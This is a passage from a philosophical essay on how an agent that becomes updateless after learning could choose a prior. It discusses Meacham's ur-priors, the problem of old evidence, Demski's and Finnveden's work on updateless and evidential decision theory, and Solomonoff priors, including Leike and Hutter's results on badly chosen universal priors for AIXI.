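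Finding the closest rational function is also difficult. Suppose the agent started with a credence of 0.95 in being strong and 0.35 in being weak, which add up to 1.3. It could divide both by 1.3, which keeps their ratio and puts s at about 0.73, or subtract 0.15 from each, which moves the pair the shortest distance on a graph and puts s at 0.8. The agent should give its unit under the first repair but keep it under the second. Meacham acknowledges that the loaded accounts of initial credences and evidential standards are incomplete without a measure of closeness. Even with such a measure, two rational functions might be equally close. Meacham finds that every natural way of stating the rule then has some defect. The rule may let an agent switch back and forth between the tied functions, give no guidance on correcting past mistakes, or give one function precedence for no apparent reason.

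Standards can change without new evidence. In Meacham's example, two theories fit the evidence equally well, but one is simpler and the other more unified. Someone who comes to care less about simplicity may reasonably shift credence towards the unified theory. In the transfer example, suppose a simple theory of contests would put s at 0.7 and a more unified one at 0.8, and the agent used to favour simplicity but now favours unification. The agent should give if its ur-prior is its initial credences, but keep if its ur-prior represents its present standards. Meacham describes no norms for how standards should change, and thinks there may be none.

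Several functions can fit one belief history. Meacham notes that if an agent has always been certain of E, up(E) can be any number above 0 and up to 1, and conditioning on E will still yield every credence the agent has ever had. These functions are the mixtures described in the previous section, and even a complete record of the agent's beliefs would not narrow them down.

An agent's earlier uncertainty about the outcome helps only a little. Suppose the agent has always known that it trained well, and had a credence of 0.9 in being strong until it learned the result. Its history fixes up(strong | trained) at 0.9 but places no limit on up(strong | untrained), and up(trained) only has to be above zero. Suppose up(trained) is 1/2. If up(strong | untrained) is 0.1, then s is 0.5 before any evidence and the agent should give. If up(strong | untrained) is 0.9, then s is 0.9 and the agent should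 keep.

Meacham considers loaded evidential standards the most promising account overall, and thinks the bare functional account is strictly better than ordinary conditioning, provided agents come into existence with no evidence. But these judgments are about rules for updating. An agent that only wants to know what to believe now can have many ur-priors, because they all agree once it conditions on its evidence. A late adopter has to choose among them because of what they imply about possibilities its evidence has ruled out.

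Some philosophers hold that each body of evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. On that view, there is one correct ur-prior, and rational standards cannot change. But as Meacham points out, claiming that this ur-prior exists does not specify what it is. The agent and the counterparty could both accept that s has one correct value and still disagree about whether it is 0.8 or 0.7.

### The problem of old evidence

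Philosophers of science need earlier credences to explain how evidence supports theories. On a natural Bayesian account, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E would raise one's credence in H. Like the definition of relevance in the previous section, this account gives evidence no weight once one is certain of it. Clark Glymour raised this problem in 1980 with the example of Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun. Astronomers had already known for decades about an anomaly in how the perihelion shifts over time when Einstein discovered that general relativity explains the shift. He took this as powerful evidence for the theory.

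Meacham separates two puzzles. The first is how discovering the connection between a theory and an old observation can raise one's credence in the theory. The second, which bears directly on a late adopter, is how an observation one is already certain of can support a theory at all. Answering the second question requires a credence function in which the observation is still uncertain.

Colin Howson and others have proposed asking what one would believe without the evidence. A late adopter could ask the same thing, and take s to be the credence it would have in being strong if it hadn't learned the result. But there are many ways of not having learned the result. The contest might still be going on, or the agent might have missed the announcement or never taken an interest in contests. Its credence could differ in each case, and the question doesn't specify which to imagine.

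Patrick Maher gave an example in which the answer is clear but wrong. An author knows that their work is popular and takes its popularity as a sign of its importance. They would not have taken popularity as a sign of importance if they had not known the work was popular. By Howson's test, then, popularity is no evidence of importance for this author, although the author thinks it is. The test gives the wrong answer because removing the author's knowledge that the work is popular also changes their opinion about what popularity would show. The credences a late adopter would have had in ignorance could differ from its present ones for the same reason.

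Another idea is to use the credences one actually had before learning the evidence. Meacham objects that the order of learning then matters when it shouldn't. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin twice. The hypothesis that it lands heads at least once starts with probability 3/4. Hearing that the first toss was heads raises this to 1, so hearing that the second was also heads adds nothing. Had the reports come in the opposite order, only the second toss would have counted as support. Also, an agent that had the evidence from the start has no earlier credences to use.

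Ellery Eells and Branden Fitelson avoid the dependence on order by starting from the credences the agent had before getting any relevant evidence. They add back only the background evidence B that is assumed in the context of the question, and then ask whether E raises the credence in H. Meacham replaces these early credences with an ur-prior, up, so that the method also works for agents that had E from the start. E supports H if up(H | B and E) is greater than up(H | B).

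A late adopter could use up(strong | B) as its s, but it would still need to choose B. Suppose its ur-prior gives an s of 0.5 on no evidence and 0.9 given its training record. Then it should give if B is empty and keep if B includes the record. For a question about support, the context usually indicates what to take for granted. The context also does this in counterfactual mugging, where there is a coin toss to set aside. Nothing in the transfer example indicates whether the agent should set aside its training or include it in B.

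### Separating evidence from reasoning

A late adopter also has to set aside facts without losing its ability to reason about what remains. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin recommend a prior that uses the agent's present understanding but leaves out what it has observed.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents can rush to make commitments in order to influence one another, before they have thought enough. In the comments under *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo objects that the reconstruction presupposes a clean distinction between empirical evidence and logical evidence, meaning what an agent learns by reasoning. Kokotajlo doubts that the two are that distinct, and argues that even if they are, the original problem may return for logical evidence, because agents revise their priors as they continue to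 reason.

The difficulty with logical evidence is easiest to see in a version of counterfactual mugging that depends on a mathematical claim instead of a coin. Suppose the agent first hears of the claim when it sees a proof of it. If it keeps everything it has learned by reasoning, it keeps the proof, so its "prior" for the claim is 1 and it will refuse to pay. If it sets the proof aside, it needs a credence it never had. It also has to decide which other results to set aside, since the claim may follow in two lines from theorems it has known for years.

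One of the post's authors replies that nobody knows how to assign such logical priors, but that this is a problem for every decision theory that relies on them, not just the open-minded kind. This is a fair defence of *Open-minded updatelessness*, which lists logical priors among the issues it leaves open, but it doesn't give a late adopter the prior it needs. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that disregarding only empirical evidence would help somewhat, and for coin tosses that evidence is easy to separate out.

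Reconstructing an earlier prior is much harder when an agent learned how to reason about a subject from the very fact it wants to set aside. Suppose the agent in the transfer example had always judged contestants by their experience, and half of those with its level of experience had turned out strong. Surprised by its own win, it looks for an explanation, notices that it played patiently, and finds in the records that eight of the ten other patient players also turned out strong. It now wants to reconstruct s. It gets 0.5 and should give if it uses experience alone, but it gets 0.8 and should keep if it uses patience. It can't correct for this by deleting its own result from the data, because that result was never among the ten and affected only which trait it checked.

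One reply is that the origin of a method doesn't matter if other evidence supports it. Patience does predict success in the ten other cases, and an agent that ignores this on purpose makes a worse forecast than it could. This reply seems right for predicting the next contest, but for ranking policies it leaves out what the agent would have done after a different result. If the agent had turned out weak, it might have tried to explain its failure, noticed that it started with a small stake, and found that only three in ten such players turned out strong. It would then have put s at 0.3, which makes giving clearly the better policy. But the counterparty decides based on what the agent would do if strong. The counterparty predicts that a strong agent would arrive at 0.8 and keep its unit, so it gives the weak agent nothing.

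The agent might look for a prior under which it would have discovered the importance of patience without having won. Such a prior always exists if we allow sufficiently odd ones. But to pick it out, the agent would already have to know that patience was important, so its choice would depend on the knowledge it was trying to exclude.

*Open-minded updatelessness* suggests that the agent adopt general principles for assigning priors and apply them to whatever possibilities it is aware of, rather than subtract facts from its present beliefs. In the post's example, an agent in a bargaining problem becomes aware of a new type of opponent and, by a principle of indifference, gives each of the two types it can now conceive of a probability of 1/2. Applied to strong and weak, the same principle sets s at 1/2 whichever way the contest went. The post calls this example unrealistic and offers a more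 realistic version, in which the agent considers what evolutionary processes might have shaped its opponents' reasoning and how likely each process was. That should give a better prior, but an agent would ordinarily learn about such processes from empirical evidence, so it would again have to decide which observations to keep.

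## Whether an informed agent has reason to act on an earlier prior

Suppose the agent in the transfer example has settled which observations to set aside and has arrived at a value for s. It may still doubt the point of using it. The agent knows that it is strong, and nothing it does now can bring 3 units to a weak version of itself that never existed. A sceptic can turn this doubt into an argument:

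1. An agent should choose the option that is best by its present beliefs.
2. Present beliefs give the excluded possibilities a probability of 0, so what would have happened in them adds nothing to the value of any option.
3. Acting on an earlier prior is one of the agent's options, so the agent should assess it in the same way.

If s is 0.5, acting on the prior means handing over a unit, which is worth −1 by the agent's present beliefs. If s is 0.9, it means keeping the unit, which the agent would have done anyway. Acting on an earlier prior therefore either leaves the agent worse off by its present beliefs or makes no difference, so the sceptic concludes that there is no reason to look for one.

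### The value of one's own beliefs

A result about the practical value of credences seems to support the sceptic. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, values a credence by the decisions it leads to. Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't, while leaving it at home is worth −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. She should take it if her credence in rain is above 2/5. With a credence of 0.3, she leaves it at home, for an expected value of −1.2. If she decided with a credence of 0.6, she would take it, which has an expected value of −1.7 by her actual credence of 0.3.

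Alice often doesn't know which decisions are coming, so Levinstein uses a theorem by M. J. Schervish to average over them. Let q be the credence at which a decision tips from one option to the other. Let m(q) be the weight Alice gives to decisions that tip at q, which depends on how likely she is to face them and how much is at stake. If her credence is x but she decides with a credence of y, her expected loss changes with y at the rate

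(y − x) · m(y).

This is negative while y is below x and positive once y is above it, so whatever mix of decisions she expects, her expected loss is lowest when y equals x, her actual credence. An agent that is certain of being strong has an x of 1. Suppose it considers every tipping point equally likely, and the losses from the two possible mistakes in each decision add up to 1 unit. It then expects to lose 0.005 units by deciding with a credence of 0.9, and 0.125 units by deciding with a credence of 0.5.

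Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* discusses this result in an imagined argument with a critic who wants updateless agents to keep one prior permanently. The critic cites Levinstein to show that an agent will always rate its own prior as the best available. But the result also counts against an agent that becomes updateless only after learning, because that agent would rate its current beliefs, which are its posterior, above its earlier prior.

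Demski replies that the result holds only for rival beliefs that the agent can specify completely. Levinstein allows this too. Suppose Alice knows that her team has a 75% chance of winning if Jake pitches and a 25% chance otherwise, and her own credence in a win is 0.5. Bob has looked up who is pitching, so his credence is either 0.75 or 0.25, but she doesn't know which. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. By this measure, Alice expects an inaccuracy of 0.25 for her own credence and 0.1875 for Bob's, so she would rather use his to decide. Once Bob tells her his credence, she adopts it and again rates her own as the best. Demski's critic therefore sees this as ordinary learning that requires no change of prior. Demski answers that an agent may be too small to represent all the ways better beliefs might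 turn out.

This reply gives a late adopter less support than it may seem to, because Alice defers to Bob on the grounds that he knows more than she does, whereas the earlier prior comes from a time when the agent knew less. Even if the agent has no idea what s was, it can be sure that any s below 1 is less accurate than its present credence about whether it is strong.

The result's assumptions are a bigger problem for the sceptic. Levinstein assumes that neither an agent's acts nor its credences affect the events it is betting on. A counterparty that predicts the agent's policy breaks this assumption, because what a weak agent receives depends on what it would have done if strong. Before the contest, an agent with an s of 0.5 knows that its posterior will be perfectly accurate, but its expected payoff is zero if it will act on that posterior and one unit if its policy is to give. Levinstein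 also cites a theorem by I. J. Good that free information never has a negative expected value. Here, learning the contest's outcome before deciding leaves such an agent one unit worse off on average.

Judged from before the contest, the most accurate beliefs are not always the best ones to act on. But an agent that already knows it is strong can accept this and still see giving only as a loss.

### Meacham's reply

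Several people have asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial credences rather than its current ones. Meacham finds the worry natural but hard to turn into a good argument. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility in the standard way, the complaint begs the question, because it assumes the rule that cohesive decision theory rejects. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows the theory is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. Meacham holds that we are justified in accepting the theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively correct answers.

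This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the sceptic's first premise as too obvious to need defending. But it doesn't give a strong agent a reason to hand over its unit, because intuitions about cases like this one differ. Meacham also admits that cohesive decision theory has counterintuitive results. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always contains a thousand dollars. According to the evidential version of the theory, the agent should leave the thousand even if both boxes are transparent and it can see the million. The theory also implies that an alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere they enjoy, even if they expect to start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

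### Who receives the gain

Meacham's theory is most attractive in the case of Satan's apple, where Eve herself ends up better off. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes "all-upside" cases, in which the agent gains in the situation where it decides, from "mixed-upside" cases such as counterfactual mugging. In mixed-upside cases, the gain goes to other possible versions of the agent, which the deciding agent no longer believes are real.

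Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted. An agent that does so, treats the prediction as settled and takes both boxes gets only $1,000, because the predictor can foresee this. An agent that ignores the prediction and takes one box gets $1 million.

An agent doesn't need to reconstruct a prior in an all-upside case, because one policy is better whatever the probabilities are. In a mixed-upside case, Demski says, whether a policy has a higher expected value depends entirely on the prior. The transfer example is a mixed-upside case, since the strong agent loses by the transfer and only a weak one would have gained.

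A commenter objects that the gains go to a different possible self in both cases. An agent that finds an empty box can prevent that situation from arising by choosing differently, whereas the agent that gives Omega $100 exists whatever it does. Demski accepts the commenter's description but keeps the distinction. In an all-upside case the agent replaces a worse situation with a better one, and in a mixed-upside case it takes a gamble. An agent can therefore accept updateless choice where it gains and reject it elsewhere, as in asymptotic decision theory, an earlier proposal that Demski mentions. The sceptic can accept this compromise and still refuse to give anything in the transfer example.

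### What an agent becomes when it rewrites itself

Another commenter under *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out that even an ordinary expected utility maximizer should agree to become updateless before tomorrow's counterfactual mugging. In the transfer example, an agent with an s of 0.5 gains one unit on average by rewriting itself before the contest.

By the same reasoning, a strong agent should not rewrite itself after the contest into one that gives. It may still want to bind itself for the next contest. If it now thinks it has a 0.6 chance of being strong after that contest, a policy of giving then is worth 3 − 2.4 = 0.6 units. Dai called this freezing. The rewritten agent is updateless only about what it had not yet learned when it rewrote itself, so it gives after the next contest but not after this one.

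It may not even be updateless in the usual sense about the future. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* asks what kind of successor an evidential decision theorist would choose. In one example, Alice and Bob each deploy a successor, and each successor can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can deploy either a program that never pays or an updateless evidential agent that maximizes expected utility by Alice's prior. She thinks Bob is equally likely to deploy either kind, and that two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike.

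If Alice deploys the updateless agent, it will pay. It values paying at about 0.5 × $10 − $1, or $4, because its payment is evidence that a similar agent on Bob's side pays too. But Alice's choice of successor is no evidence of what Bob or his successor will do. She therefore assigns the same chance to receiving $10 whichever program she deploys, and she saves a dollar by deploying the one that never pays. Alice and the updateless agent disagree despite using the same prior, because only the agent's decision is evidence about what happens on Bob's side.

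Finnveden expects this to hold more generally. The successor would benefit the agents its parent was correlated with at the time of the rewriting, and would look for evidence about which agents those were. Finnveden sets aside cases where agents observe or predict one another. If Alice and Bob could see each other's successors, deploying the updateless agent would be much better.

A commenter under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* extends the argument to agents that are already updateless. Such an agent may not want its later self to base decisions on correlations that its earlier decision lacked. Demski replies that one could rule this out by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier decision to enforce it. The commenter considers this a big assumption, because a person who programs an AI probably decides much as other people would, while a superintelligence acting a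 thousand years later would mostly be correlated with other superintelligences.

How early the agent rewrites itself also matters a great deal. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* defends the successor an evidential agent would choose for itself as a conventional alternative to updateless decision theory. This successor should do well at problems the original agent anticipated, "which is arguably the reasonable thing to ask". But an agent free to modify itself might start the moment it exists, when it knows almost nothing, and would then keep commitments based on a very poor prior. An agent that rewrites itself late has the opposite problem, since by then it knows too much.

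### Reasons for going further back

Self-modification gives a late adopter no reason to act on a prior from before the present, so any such reason must come from elsewhere. It might come from consistency over time, because an agent that acts on its posterior will predictably do things that its earlier self would have given something up to prevent. Meacham counts it in a decision rule's favour if the rule is "self-recommending", meaning that it ranks its followers' behaviour among the best. Causal decision theory fails this test in the Satan's apple case, and evidential decision theory fails it in the transparent boxes case.

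Consistency supports acting on credences the agent actually held, but it doesn't determine which ones. An agent whose s was 0.5 at first and 0.9 after training would have wanted to bind itself to give when s was 0.5 and to keep when s was 0.9. It could defer to its first credences, as though it had been consistent all along, but it has acted on its posteriors for years. No one has shown that being updateless guarantees consistency, either. Demski knows of no theorem that an updateless agent would choose to remain one, and suspects that an agent with a broad, ignorant prior would probably rewrite itself.

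Demski also describes a counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week, forever, and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid on tails. If paying was right in the first week, it is also right by the same prior in every later week, although by the hundredth the agent may well feel foolish. One way to avoid paying forever is a rule that Demski calls Eventual Learning. The agent always acts on somewhat outdated beliefs, but those beliefs eventually include every fact it learns. If it acts on beliefs that are ten weeks old, it pays for about ten weeks and then stops.

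Demski doesn't endorse this rule as a requirement of rationality, and one commenter sees nothing wrong with paying every week. If a late adopter did follow the rule, its behavior would depend on how long ago it learned that it was strong. With a ten-week delay, an agent that found out yesterday might go back to its earlier s, while one that found out years ago would not.

Correlation with others who reason alike can also give an agent a reason to be generous. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol can each pay $1 to send either of the others $3. Alice thinks that choosing an action raises by 0.5 the chance that Bob chooses the matching one. Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice, but none of them sees any influence in the other direction. If Alice sends money to Carol, that is evidence that Bob sends money to Alice, so she expects to gain 0.5 × $3 − $1, or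 50 cents. If she sends money to Bob, that is evidence that he sends money to Carol, which is worth nothing to Alice.

Alice can see this gain by her present beliefs, so she doesn't need an earlier prior. If she did look back, Finnveden's analysis would suggest what to set aside. When Alice estimates how much influence Carol thinks she has over Alice's decision, Alice must ignore the decision itself, because nobody can influence a decision that is taken as given. She can take account of anything her action didn't cause. By this rule, a strong agent would still take account of its strength, because its decision didn't cause it to be strong. Finnveden also notes that a deal between agents with equal chances of gaining power may collapse once they learn who has it.

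Fuller coordination would need a shared prior. Meacham suggests a version of cohesive decision theory that assigns a strategy to every possible agent and ranks these assignments by an objective ur-prior, which avoids the "awkward task of selecting an agent to get priors from". This version supports one particular prior only if an objective ur-prior exists.

A third reason is that others may treat an agent better if they can predict that it will give. The agent can use its present beliefs to work out what a policy of giving is worth in future dealings. If giving now would convince later counterparties that it is reliable, and it expects to gain more than a unit from them, even the sceptic would tell it to give. Past predictions are different because, to take them into account, the agent has to go back to an earlier prior. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* reports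 that updateless theorists disagree about how far back it should go. On the strongest view, it should go back to before its own creation, in case others reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. The prior would then contain only what pure reason can establish. The post objects that this greatly magnifies any error in the prior, and that an agent acting on badly mistaken beliefs may never find out that they are wrong.

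In the comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski argues that an agent shouldn't adopt the predictor's prior just to be predictable, because some counterfactual muggings are bad deals. Suppose Omega asks for $10 and would have paid a million dollars in a world that the agent always considered incredibly unlikely. The agent shouldn't pay just because Omega thought that world likely. But the agent does need beliefs about how Omega picks its questions, as the later discussion shows. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers to pay only if they are true, the agent should refuse, however unsure it is about each statement.

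Moral impartiality is a different kind of reason. An agent might think it unfair to favour the position in which it happened to end up. This would support using weights that are chosen to be fair to each position, whether or not they match credences the agent ever had.

### A standard other than accuracy

These reasons support different priors, and some support no earlier prior. Demski reaches a related conclusion in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* by asking which prior people should give an updateless AI if they already knew exactly what humans value. The critic says it should be our own. A broader prior would make the AI sacrifice things we care about for worlds we don't believe in, and a better-informed one would make it turn down trades we would endorse.

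But people don't know exactly what their own prior is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two candidates, and according to the true one, acting on the other would be a catastrophe. An AI that stayed updateless about which was correct might still cause that catastrophe, even if it gave them equal weight. The critic agrees that the AI should learn which candidate is right and then act on it. Demski thinks people are also still finding out which prior to use, so they shouldn't be fully updateless either. Demski also comes to prefer the term "the correct prior" to "our prior", because the uncertainty seems to be about which beliefs we ought to endorse.

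A commenter objects that an updateless agent can already handle this, since its best policy may be to find out which hypothesis is true and act accordingly. Demski answers with an agent that gives equal weight to two hypotheses about what is valuable. A world full of rainbows is worth 100 on the first, and a world full of puppies is worth 90 on the second. If each hypothesis applies only to the world in which it is true, finding out is worth 95 on average and always making rainbows is worth 50. Now suppose that, on each hypothesis, what happens in the other world counts just as much. Finding out is still worth 95, but always making rainbows is worth 100, so the agent makes rainbows even after learning that the puppy hypothesis is true. Demski thinks that hypotheses about the correct prior can prevent learning in the same way, and that a broad prior will contain some of them.

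Another critic asks why it should be safe for an agent to learn even which beliefs it endorses, since somebody could punish it for that too. Demski is willing to assume that nobody does, as long as the resulting theory still behaves sensibly if the assumption fails.

Accuracy can't determine which prior is correct. Omega's coin landed tails, so the most accurate credence in tails was 1, and an agent that started with that credence would never pay. By the same standard, the best s in the transfer example is 1. So when we call Omega's coin fair, we can't just mean that 50–50 odds matched the result. Demski concludes that choosing a prior for updateless decisions requires "a normative standard on probability distributions beyond mere accuracy". A footnote partially suggests such a standard, on which a toss is fair if it fits naturally into a series of tosses that come out about half heads and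 have no other exploitable pattern. A contest also belongs to a series, but which series depends on whether the agent compares itself with equally experienced players or with patient ones.

One commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* is not sure that the prior is subjective, and regards working out what it should be as "part of the overall project of philosophy". One of the people behind *Open-minded updatelessness* adds that its proposal allows for an objective prior, if reflection on how to set priors leads to one.

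In a discussion of Robin Hanson's proposal that agents should assess their priors from an imagined standpoint that comes before them, Wei Dai found it troubling that researchers have paid so little attention to how one becomes rational, compared with defining what rationality is. Demski quotes this passage in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, agrees that the gap is serious, and raises the late adopter's difficulty in a general form: the agent never had the beliefs that belong to the imagined standpoint, so it is unclear why it should give them any weight. Demski has no explanation for why people still find arguments from such standpoints relevant to what they should believe.

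## Simplicity priors

An agent could also use a prior that doesn't depend on what it or anyone else has ever believed. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that gives more weight to possibilities that shorter computer programs can describe. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) presents it as completing the Bayesian framework, which explains how to get from a prior to a posterior but not how to choose the prior. With such a prior, a late adopter would only have to compare the lengths of descriptions instead of remembering or imagining its earlier beliefs.

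### Weights from program lengths

Suppose we write everything an observer could see as a string of 0s and 1s. We then choose a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can carry out any computation, and toss a fair coin to produce its program bit by bit. The chance that the tosses spell out a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^−ℓ. Solomonoff's prior for a string x is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x:

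M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p).

The sum includes every program p that prints such a string, except those that only add unneeded bits to a shorter one. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so the shortest programs count most. The length of the shortest program is called the Kolmogorov complexity, K. A closely related version gives a hypothesis H the weight 2^−K(H).

In the transfer example, suppose a world in which the agent is strong takes 10 bits to describe and one in which it is weak takes 12. The strong world has four times the weight, so s is 0.8. Giving is worth 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, and the agent refuses. If the strong world's description were only one bit shorter than the weak world's, s would be 2/3 and giving would be worth a third of a unit. Omega's stakes leave more room for error, because refusing is better only if the description of tails is at least seven bits shorter than that of heads.

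No one can calculate these weights exactly, because no general method can identify the programs that will run forever without printing anything more. The agent can run more programs for longer, and the total for each world will never fall. But s depends on the ratio of the totals, which can rise or fall. If the agent discovers an 11-bit program for the weak world in addition to the 12-bit one, s drops from 0.8 to 4/7, and the agent should give. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out the same defect in predictions from this prior, where a later approximation need not be more accurate than an earlier one.

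### The invariance theorem

The length of a description depends on the programming language. In a language that swaps the two lengths, s is 0.2, giving is worth 2.2 units, and the agent gives.

The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can do. A universal language can run programs from any other language with the help of an interpreter, a fixed piece of code placed in front of them. If the interpreter for language V takes k bits in language U, every program in V has an equivalent in U that is at most k bits longer. Its weight therefore falls by a factor of at most 2^k. Applying this in both directions gives the form of the theorem in *Realism about the external world* (2026):

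c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x),

where the constants c and C are the same for every x. The paper notes that theorists usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant for this reason.

The constants can be enormous, though. A 100-bit interpreter allows a weight to change by a factor of about 10^30. Swapping the lengths in the transfer example changes each weight by a factor of only 4, so the theorem doesn't rule out the swap.

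For an agent that predicts a long sequence and keeps updating, even a large constant does little harm. Suppose a language gives a false hypothesis 2^20 (roughly a million) times the weight of the true one. Each observation that is twice as likely under the true hypothesis halves this advantage. After 20 such observations the two have equal weight, and after 30 the true one has about a thousand times the weight of the false one. More generally, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites the result that for any computable sequence the number of wrong predictions is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Changing the language changes this bound only by a constant.

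In the transfer example, the agent ranks its policies by the weights from before it learned that it was strong, so later evidence can't correct the language in this way. No amount of further evidence that the agent is strong would change the value of s set by the language.

Sterkenburg separates two ways of reading the theorem. If we fix two languages and let a sequence grow, the complexities they assign, divided by the sequence's length, converge. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the languages, the ratio between the probabilities they assign "can be literally anything". The late adopter picks its language after the outcome is fixed, so the convergence doesn't help it. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) similarly proves that the relative weights of any finite set of hypotheses depend entirely on the language, and that the choice of language can overwhelm any finite amount of data.

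The usual remedy is to put what one already knows in front of the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests that, at the extreme, this could include all scientific knowledge, making the string so long that the choice of machine would hardly affect predictions. A late adopter can't include everything it knows, because it knows that it is strong, and including that fact makes s equal to 1. It could include only part of its knowledge, but it would have to decide which part, as it did when it looked for an ur-prior.

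Even an agent that updates can't fully rely on convergence. Defenders of the Solomonoff prior appeal to convergence to answer the worry that it depends on the choice of language, and to computable approximations to answer the worry that it is uncomputable. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that they can't do both, because no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run as the prior it approximates.

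According to Sterkenburg, the simplicity prior's distinctive virtue is that its predictions eventually become correct for every computable pattern, and this holds equally for every universal language. That is a reason to trust an agent's beliefs after enough data, but not to trust the initial ratio between strong and weak, which is the only part of the prior that the transfer example uses.

### Agents with badly chosen languages

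AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, starts with a Solomonoff-style prior over all computable environments, conditions on everything it observes, and chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward. Leike and Hutter show that a bad language can make AIXI behave very badly despite all this updating.

One of their constructions is the indifference prior. Suppose the agent cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions at each. In the bad language, every program begins with m extra bits, and the machine reverses the agent's action at each step whose extra bit is 1. The bits are random, so every pattern of reversals is equally likely. The agent's actions therefore don't affect the probabilities of its observations during those steps, and all policies are tied for best.

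The dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. For any computable policy, such as never moving, there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter mix this environment with an ordinary universal prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. The mixture still gives some weight to every computable environment, so it also counts as universal.

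While the agent obeys, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so no evidence shifts the weight between them. If ε is 0.01, the agent remains about 99% sure it is in the punishing environment. With rewards between 0 and 1, it expects less than 0.01 from disobeying, so it obeys as long as the policy's expected reward under the ordinary prior is higher than that. For example, AIXI can get stuck with a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, although random guessing would get half right. Leike and Hutter conclude that for every computable policy there is a universal prior under which it is arbitrarily close to optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents a resource-limited version of AIXI from taking any action at all.

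These languages are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but some are close to ordinary languages. With an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only 7 extra bits to run programs from the ordinary language. An interpreter that runs dogmatic-language programs in the ordinary language has to include the policy, which takes few bits if the policy is simple.

AIXI gets stuck because it never tries the forbidden actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that exploration can alleviate the problem, for example through Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration can't help a late adopter in the transfer example, because no experiment will reveal which language it should have used to weigh a possibility that it already knows to be false.

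### The search for a natural language

A preferred language would settle the matter, but two ways of choosing one fail. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short interpreters to and from some reference machine, but note that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. *The Relativity of Induction* shows that choosing the simplest language doesn't work either, because whichever language one starts with comes out as the simplest.

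In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines using a process in which they emulate one another at random. Each machine's weight would depend on how often the process visited it in the long run. He showed that no stable set of weights exists by constructing an endless chain of machines, each very likely to emulate the next, along which the process can drift forever.

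*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would be the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. The paper also reports that Solomonoff had found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, and that he considered subjectivity desirable and necessary to the theory. The physical proposal poses an extra problem for an agent that adopts its prior after learning, since most of what we know about which small machines are possible comes from observation.

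If the agent averages over all languages, it still has to choose the weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that a weighted average of the Solomonoff priors for all universal machines is itself the Solomonoff prior for some single machine. In the transfer example, if the agent gives weight w to the language in which s is 0.8 and the rest to the one in which s is 0.2, the average is 0.2 + 0.6w. It should keep its unit only if w is above 11/12. Equal weights would favour giving, but they might not if the list contained different languages.

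*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that people agree on a "Schelling point" machine, one that stands out enough for everyone to converge on it, and then use interpreters to write programs in whatever language they like. This keeps the constants small, and the paper argues that the exact choice of machine then matters little. But two bits still matter in the transfer example. If the agent and its counterparty both used the agreed machine, they would at least get the same s, though that would not show that it was the right one.

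Sterkenburg doubts that any argument for a natural machine can rely on the theory alone. Such arguments "look suspiciously like arguments for particular inductive biases", meaning assumptions about what the world is probably like. If so, a late adopter that defends its choice of language is defending a prior on grounds outside the theory.

### Whether simplicity removes hindsight

Hutter makes a strong case that this prior is at least unaffected by hindsight. The weight 2^−K(H) depends only on the length of H's description, so general relativity gets the same prior weight whether or not astronomers have measured Mercury's orbit. If someone constructs a hypothesis to fit known facts, they have to write those facts into it, which makes it longer and less probable. Because the prior covers all computable hypotheses from the start, nobody has to add new ones after seeing the data.

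This works better for Mercury than for the contest. A table of planetary positions takes many bits to write down, so a simplicity prior heavily penalizes a hypothesis that copies it. Writing "strong rather than weak" into a hypothesis adds very little to the penalty, because it is only one bit.

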